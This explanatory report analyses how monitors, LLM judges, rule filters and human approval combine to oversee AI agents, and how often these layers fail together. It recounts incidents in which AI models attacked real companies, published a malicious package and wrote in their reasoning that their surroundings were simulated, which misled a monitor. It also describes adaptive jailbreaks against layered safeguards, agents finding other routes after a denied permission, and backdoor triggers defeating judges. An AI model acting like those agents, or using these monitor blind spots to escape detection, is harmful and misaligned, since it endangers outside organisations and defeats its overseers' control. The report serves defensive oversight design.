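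In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

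The incidents involved no known trigger, but they show how monitors perform on real misbehaviour. Anthropic later ran several monitors over the records, and the table gives the share of each model's actions that two of them flagged. Auto mode, a Claude Code feature, checks each action before it runs, and the offline monitor reads the record afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
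|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | about 50% | – | – |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as true. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written that it had caused real harm. A firm could run its monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either version flags. This would roughly double the cost and raise more false alarms, but each version would have caught something the other missed.

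Anthropic also says that its new blocking monitor reliably catches this behaviour, but the company built the monitor after the incidents, with this kind of failure in mind. Its standard classifiers for hacking would also have stopped all three incidents. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they flag so much legitimate work.

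### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector had gone through the 141,006 runs, caught all six bad ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, so only one alarm in 236 would have been real. In general, if a share $b$ of runs is harmful, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$
P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} .
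$$

Here $b$ is 6 in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. With $d = 1$, the result depends almost entirely on $f$:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 1 or 2 | 81% |

Most of the detector's alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags fewer than one in 23,500 harmless runs. The monitorability score doesn't reflect this. A detector that caught every real case and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would score 0.99, yet it would raise 1,410 false alarms alongside six real ones.

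The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it applies to runs or to single actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors on different actions are independent, it will flag at least one action in 63% of harmless runs that are 100 actions long. Yang's best judge had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean about five false alarms a day on the office agent's 500 daily tool calls. Ordinary office work might produce fewer, because Yang's collections included some deliberately difficult harmless cases.

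Anthropic used a two-stage check when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of those, people would have had to check 92,000 extra transcripts.

The wider search found no further cases as serious. But Anthropic had by then discovered a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its July search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. A monitor can't flag a session it never receives, so the firm should check that every session of the office agent reaches the monitor, including sessions that crash or that someone starts by hand.

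### When the alarm comes too late

Anthropic found the July incidents within about a day of starting to look, but the earliest had happened in April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The package library's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but by then it had run on the 15 systems.

How fast a monitor must be to prevent harm during a task depends on how many actions separate the first warning sign from the harm. Mythos 5 decided to publish the package at around action 67 and published it at around action 1,400, so even a slow monitor would have had plenty of time. Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 and started to download its users' email addresses at action 1,841. A monitor that read the record every 50 actions could easily have noticed only after the download had started.

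The office agent may read the email about the archive migration and delete the folder in its next tool call, without any warning. Only a check before the action can prevent this. A later alarm is useful mainly for starting the recovery while the backups still exist. After a leak, an alarm still lets the firm warn its clients and revoke the agent's credentials before the trigger arrives again.

A reasonable arrangement is to make the agent wait for a monitor's verdict before the few actions that would be hard to undo, and to review everything else afterwards. This keeps the delay small and reduces false alarms, because the blocking monitor judges perhaps five calls a day instead of 500.

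### Few examples to learn from

A trigger that rarely fires gives few examples for training or testing a monitor. If the office agent makes 125,000 tool calls a year and one in 100,000 is harmful, the firm will see about one example a year. With only six runs to test on, a monitor that caught all of them could still miss up to 39% of such runs, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the runs are independent, but four of them were attempts at the same test, so the miss rate could be even higher.

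Developers therefore stage examples of misbehaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which gives a monitor far more to learn from than the original incidents. But the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A monitor trained on such runs might learn to recognise simulations. The firm could also stage a bulk deletion without knowing any trigger, but the record would lack whatever normally leads up to a triggered deletion.

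The labels used to train a monitor can also be wrong. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A monitor trained on decisions like these would learn to ignore real problems.

A detector of sudden behavioural change learns what the agent normally does and raises an alarm when the agent departs from it, so it doesn't need examples of harmful behaviour. Suppose the office agent deletes two files a day on average, and the deletions are independent of each other. Ten or more deletions in one day would happen by chance about once in 21,000 days, so an alarm set at ten should almost never be false.

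Real work is less regular. If the manager clears out old projects every quarter, the detector will raise four false alarms a year, and malicious deletions triggered on a clear-out day will look normal. The detector must also count the files affected, since deleting a whole folder may take only one call. And if it tracks 20 quantities, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per day, it will raise about five false alarms a year even when nothing has changed. The activation monitor of Min and colleagues, which also learns from clean examples only, had the same problem.

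It is hard to say how well such detectors would work against triggered agents, because Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks which build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. Until one exists, the firm should probably use change detection for a few simple counts and set a limit on each. If the harness pauses the agent before it deletes a tenth file in one day, the firm loses at most nine files, even if nobody finds out why the agent was deleting them.

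## Human review

When the harness pauses the office agent before its tenth deletion of the day, a person has to decide whether the agent may continue. Approving single actions is one of four tasks for people overseeing an agent, and each needs different information.

| Task | What the person decides | What they need | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Whether the agent may delete this folder now | The original request, the exact action and what it will change | The harness and the file server |
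| Investigating an alarm | Whether something went wrong, and how far it spread | The full record of the task and the reason for the alarm | The monitor, and logs the agent can't alter |
| Auditing a sample | Whether ordinary work contains problems that no monitor flagged | Complete records chosen at random, and the finished work | Whoever keeps the logs |
| Deciding on release | Whether to install a new version or give the agent more freedom | Test results, past incidents and known gaps in the tests | Testers outside the team that wants the release |

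Investigations and audits depend on records that many users don't keep. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of people who work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### Who supplies the evidence

Suppose the office manager gets a request that reads "Remove old projects folder, migration complete". If the agent wrote that sentence and the manager sees nothing else, the manager depends on the agent to report its own misbehaviour. The harness could instead show that the folder holds 4,000 files, that staff edited 30 of them this week, that the command also deletes the backups, and that the manager had asked the agent only to sort the mail.

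Anthropic follows the same principle with auto mode, the Claude Code feature that checks actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When Anthropic also gave the checking model the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

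*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people benefit from better evidence. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

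Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a single statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. These facts came from a recorder that does not use the agent's own account.

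| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Added the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may not have helped further, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens could be zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe and people have less reason to expect one.

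The accuracy of the statement on the fourth screen also depends on the software behind it. In a separate test without volunteers, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest, and an easy-to-read screen that omits the crucial fact could be more reassuring than a confusing log.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue means that people who get many requests stop reading them closely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when there is evidence against it. Both can lead a reviewer to click "approve", so approval rates alone can't distinguish them.

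Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. Careful users could also have approval rates this high, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, although many of these rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than danger. Reviewing a plan also can't protect against a trigger that arrives halfway through the task.

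Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

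Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers stopped only six, so also requiring their approval would have added little to the automated check.

Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and people guarding their own files may well be more careful. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged real sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

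A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative; some reports involved both. One prompt asked permission to run a set-up script with a routine name, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

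A harness shouldn't stop asking for permission just because a user keeps approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that people who keep approving may be tired or in a hurry, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

The firm can test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a staged request to delete a folder that deletes nothing if approved. Without such a test, the firm doesn't know how often its reviewers miss a bad request. Their miss rate also matters for judging the other layers, since Yang found that switching between counting "send to a human" as a catch and counting it as a miss reversed five conclusions.

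### How much people can review

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes

$$
\frac{10{,}000 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 83 \text{ hours.}
$$

Supervising one day of one agent's work would take more than ten people, each working eight hours without a break. Thirty seconds isn't generous, since it is slightly less than the median time on the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

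The office agent makes only 500 tool calls a day, but the manager could still spend half a working day on them. The times for alarms and irreversible actions in the table are assumptions.

| What people review | Number a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action of the busy agent | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| Every tool call of the office agent | 500 | 30 seconds | 4.2 hours |
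| The office agent's false alarms, at 1% | 5 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| The office agent's irreversible actions | 5 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

Auditing a random 1% of the busy agent's actions would take 50 minutes a day at 30 seconds per action, but a single harmful action would have only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Audits are good at finding faults that recur, such as wrong figures in every tenth invoice, but would probably miss a deletion that happens once.

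### Saving review for what can't be undone

The main case for reserving human approval for irreversible actions is that the manager has time to read each request when there are only five a day, and a wrong approval matters most when nobody can reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules first refuse dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides about the rest. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

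*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working version for scientific computing. Its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because an edit there could change the agent's own permissions. The office firm should also require approval for edits that could change an agent's permissions. These edits are easy to undo in principle, but they can let the agent take actions that are hard to undo.

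Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed sometimes fails. A small edit is reversible only until the old version expires. Moving a client list into a shared folder also looks reversible, but it cannot be undone once the folder synchronises with an outside partner. The firm therefore still needs to monitor and audit the actions that no person approves.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a person denies permission, which helps when the person objected to the method but not when they objected to the goal. If the manager refuses the deletion, the office agent might try to empty the files instead. A refusal should therefore cover the outcome, and the harness should pause the task if the agent keeps trying. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

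Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers rely on). This is consistent with its experiment, which tested one dangerous command among many routine ones and so is a poor guide to how well a person would judge five important requests a day with good evidence. That arrangement seems promising, but the firm would have to test it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

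In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient gets it.
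2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot thus combines three of the four tasks: approval at first, audits later, and a release decision between stages.

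This is a sensible way to find common faults. A fault that affects 1% of cases has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. But one that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 500. In the third stage, it would occur about ten times, on average, before one of the cases fell into the 10% sample, although a physician would review any case with a noticeable side effect anyway. This rarer fault is hypothetical, and nobody has reported one like it in Nolla's system.

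Reviewing a larger first group still leaves only a small chance of catching a rare fault. In Utah's separate pilot for renewing prescriptions, run by Doctronic, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The same rare fault would have about a 12% chance of appearing among those 1,250 cases. If a trigger depends on a date after the close review ends, no number of earlier cases will reveal it.

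Agreement with physicians is also an ambiguous target. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. They judged from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it left out. A physician who accepted every recommendation would agree 100% of the time, which would look better than careful review. Having some physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation would help show whether agreement comes from good prescribing or automation bias.

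### Legal duties and the question of blame

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

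These duties depend on what the system is for. An agent that sorts mail and files documents is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a firm needs to check which date now applies.

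Critics of such requirements object that nominal oversight shifts the blame without adding protection. If the office manager clicks "approve" and the projects folder disappears, the log will contain the manager's name. The firm can then treat the loss as one person's mistake, even if it gave the manager 500 requests a day and a one-line description of each. Anthropic's experiment, in which 910 of 1,053 people approved a dangerous command, supports this objection. When most people make the same mistake, the fault lies mostly in how the review is set up.

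Naming the reviewer can still be useful, because someone who expects to answer for a decision may read more carefully, and a record of who approved what helps investigators. But this depends on the reviewer having enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and the authority to refuse without being punished for the delay.

The law can also limit how far a company can shift blame. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which authorises the Nolla pilot for 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A similar rule for office agents would give vendors a reason to care whether the approval step works. If the manager catches only one staged deletion in seven, as Anthropic's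 testers did, whoever designed that step should be held responsible for the lost folder before the manager is.

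## Measurements of whether layers fail together

Anthropic's approval experiment also gives a rough measure of how often people and software fail together. Auto mode missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If these misses were independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, but 10.4% did. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. This overlap raised the combined miss rate only slightly because the testers caught so few commands overall.

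### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang tested whether automated checks fail together by giving 1,119 agent actions to the 174 pattern-matching rules and to four LLM judges. Each layer saw only the proposed action. The miss rates below come from the 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
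| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The second judge caught about half of what the first judge missed, while the rules caught almost nine tenths. In the two-layer formula, the result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

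$$
n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}, \qquad g = \sqrt{p_1 p_2} \ \text{ for two layers.}
$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, and $n$ is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would let through as many attacks as the real stack. For the two judges, $g$ is 0.105, so

$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} \approx \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.3 .
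$$

Two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. For the rules and a judge, $g$ is 0.119 and $n$ is about 2.1, slightly above the 2 that independent layers would give.

The count can mislead when the layers have very different miss rates. If two layers have equal miss rates, the count is 1 when they miss exactly the same cases, but if the rates differ, its minimum is higher. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, yet pairing it with any of the judges would give a count of at least 1.83, even if the list caught nothing that judge had missed.

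The results for the other combinations were similar. In this table, a verdict of "review", which passes the decision to a person, counts as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges from the same company | 1.22–1.32 |
| Two judges from different companies | 1.34–1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 |

The small advantage of pairing judges from different companies is doubtful, because all the pairs behind it include one OpenAI judge whose verdicts were poorly recorded. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge, with full records, on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as two judges from one company. Buying the second judge from a different company is therefore unlikely to add much independence by itself.

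A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a further layer caught. Across the groups, the rules caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22, with some actions counted more than once. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the rules still caught 86 of the actions the judges had missed, so the judges and rules together let through as many harmful actions as before.

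These results don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. The median correlation between them was only 0.014, but there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang had planned two tests of independence. The rules failed the stricter test with every judge, and the looser test was uninformative because a clearly correlated pair of judges also passed it.

Independence also helps little if a layer misses most of the attacks. The rules missed 52.9% of attacks in the unfamiliar collection of cloud and database actions, so even if their misses had been perfectly independent of a judge's, they would have let through about half of what the judge missed. Rules with a judge beat two judges in only one of 12 comparisons on that collection, compared with all 12 on a collection that had prompted fixes to the rules.

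All three collections came from Yang's own project, so a further check used RedCode, another team's set of risky code. On 558 command-line snippets, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from 0 (the greatest possible overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules were still more independent of the judges than the judges were of each other, but much less independent than on Yang's collections. This result is probably a better guide than the main one for an agent doing work that the rules' author never considered.

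The order of the results seems robust. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, individual miss rates changed considerably, but pairs of judges still scored lower (1.20 to 1.37) than rules with a judge (1.88 to 2.18). However, no attacker in any of these tests adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that none of them matches and word it to mislead a judge.

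### Whether "review" counts as a catch

The OpenAI judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how that answer was scored.

| Measurement | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, nothing special |
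| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15–0.25, the lowest | At least 0.33, in line with the rest |
| Harmful actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in its pairs | 1.40–1.57, clearly above same-company pairs | 1.34–1.44, with about half the advantage |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The right score depends on the person who gets the request. If a judge passes a share $p$ of harmful actions outright and sends a share $q$ to a reviewer who misses a share $h$ of them, the combined miss rate is

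$$
p + q\,h .
$$

GPT-5.5 passed 1.4% and sent 8.4% to review. If the reviewer missed 86% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, the total missed would be about 8.7%, so review would stop few of them. If the reviewer missed only 10%, the total would be about 2.3%. A firm that has measured its own reviewers' miss rate can use that instead.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies probably share some mistakes, because language models in general tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or, where known, an architecture. Accurate models also agreed more, even when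 they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar r$ are worth:

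$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2 .
$$

Adding more such judges to the panel can never raise the result above $1/\bar r$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so the judges' errors may overlap less on clear cases.

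Kohli and Yang both count independent judges, but their numbers aren't comparable. Kohli's measures how much information the votes contain, which matters if the majority decides. Yang's measures how often all the layers miss at once, which matters if any one layer can block an action.

Using better judges doesn't stop them from failing together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

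A weaker judge may therefore be the better partner. Suppose these error rates, about 8% for a leading model and 34% for a small one, were miss rates. By the two-layer formula, two leading judges would both miss about 4.8% of attacks, while a leading judge and a small one would both miss about 3.6%. But if the small judge were wrong as often about harmless actions, it would object to about a third of the office agent's legitimate work, so the firm could hardly let it block anything by itself.

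Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how LLM judges and decision models, another kind of automated judge, score work against written criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds had to interpret the same text, whereas Yang's rules only match patterns.

### Seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts

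Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied attackers who keep changing a jailbreak until it works. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for odd text, an added instruction to refuse, and a method that runs several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

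They distinguish three things that "failing together" can mean:

| Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it |
| The same prompt gets past both | Give both safeguards identical prompts |
| The whole stack fails | Attack the assembled stack |

None of these predicts the others. An attacker may get past a filter for odd text with one prompt, written in fluent prose, and past a guard model with another, an innocent-sounding version of the same request, even though neither prompt would get past both. The two-layer formula applies only when both layers receive the same prompts.

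For the first meaning, correlations between pairs of the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards, and the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this, by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack already produce, though it doesn't show that they are independent.

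Much of the correlation came from the difficulty effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, since some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the reduction was only 34%. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the method. These figures vary too much to estimate how much overlap would remain if every attack were equally hard.

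On identical prompts, one odd-text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged at least 96% of the time. Two checks that hardly ever act can correlate highly whether or not their designs overlap, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in the comparison.

They then attacked whole stacks of safeguards. The prediction in this table is the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard separately. With no safeguards, 74% of requests succeeded.

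| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Four different pairs | 59–67% | 66–76% | 65–73% |

Using two safeguards together did not reduce attack success below that of the better one alone in any of the four pairs. Combining six reduced it somewhat, but less than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains much of it. Two separate attacks on the undefended model, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting the requests that beat every safeguard therefore overstates a stack's protection, and multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would overstate it more.

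The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for harmless prompts. When tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 such prompts between them, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused by itself. On a second set of harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398 of 400. It refuses too many harmless prompts to be usable, so its low attack success rate is less impressive than it looks.

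The guard model accounted for nearly all of that success, but its performance depended on the attack. The first attack recombined stock sentences and got past the guard model 3% of the time. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% got through, although this attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Other researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines by breaking their stages one after another.

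### Alignment techniques that fail for the same reasons

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about seven techniques for making models safe, mostly through training. They reasoned about which conditions would defeat each technique and did not run experiments. The table counts the techniques they mark as vulnerable.

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques, out of seven |
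|---|---|
| The model behaves dangerously in situations unlike its safety training | 6 |
| Capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
| The model starts to fake good behaviour early in development | 4 |
| Training on narrow bad examples makes the model broadly misaligned | 4 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | 2, and 1 unclear |

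The methods that fit most easily into current training share the most failure modes. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven failure modes. Training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are each vulnerable to six. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, are a better combination. In the paper's table, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous behaviour in new situations.

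This failure mode is the closest to triggered misbehaviour, since a trigger is a situation that safety training didn't cover. If Dung and Mai are right, combining several training methods will do little to stop such misbehaviour. But their counts are judgements, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

### Common causes for a triggered agent

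Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an agent with a backdoor. A trigger could bring a common cause with it, meaning one fact or event that makes several layers fail at once. If this happens in a share $c$ of attacks, and the two layers otherwise fail independently with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2 .
$$

If two layers each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same attack one time in a million. If a common cause makes both fail in one attack in 10,000, that rate rises to about one in 9,900. Tests of ordinary attacks could easily overlook such a cause. Even if Yang's 560 harmful actions were a random sample of real attacks, they might well include no example of a common cause that affects fewer than one attack in 190.

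Six common causes matter most for the office agent. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Common cause | What researchers have measured or observed | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Models judge their own recent actions leniently | One trigger affects both the agent and its judge |
| Training data | Models from different developers make the same errors | The same poisoned pages put a backdoor in both |
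| Input | False reasoning from an agent misled its monitor | One email misleads every layer that reads it |
| Credentials | Single over-broad credentials have led to incidents | One stolen key disables the gate, the logs and the backups |
| Update channel | A provider changed a judge's version without notice | One bad update weakens the agent and its judge together |
| Recognising tests | Models often recognise tests, and some then behave differently | A triggered agent passes every test before release |

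The shared model is the easiest cause of joint failure to remove. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and tool use that appeared either as the model's own earlier turn or as something the user had submitted. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that had followed an injected instruction when the code appeared as its own. Telling the model that it had written the code did not cause this bias, so starting a fresh conversation for the judge should remove much of the leniency.

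It wouldn't remove a shared backdoor, because the trigger would still be in the text. The ReAgent experiments suggest that a triggered judge may still recognise the harmful action, unless the attacker has also trained it to approve such actions.

Different base models could still be trained on the same poisoned web pages if their developers both collected them. But the experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that the rest of the training data affects whether a backdoor forms, so the same poison might work in one model and fail in the other. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the errors that models share are not good evidence about it because their cause is unknown.

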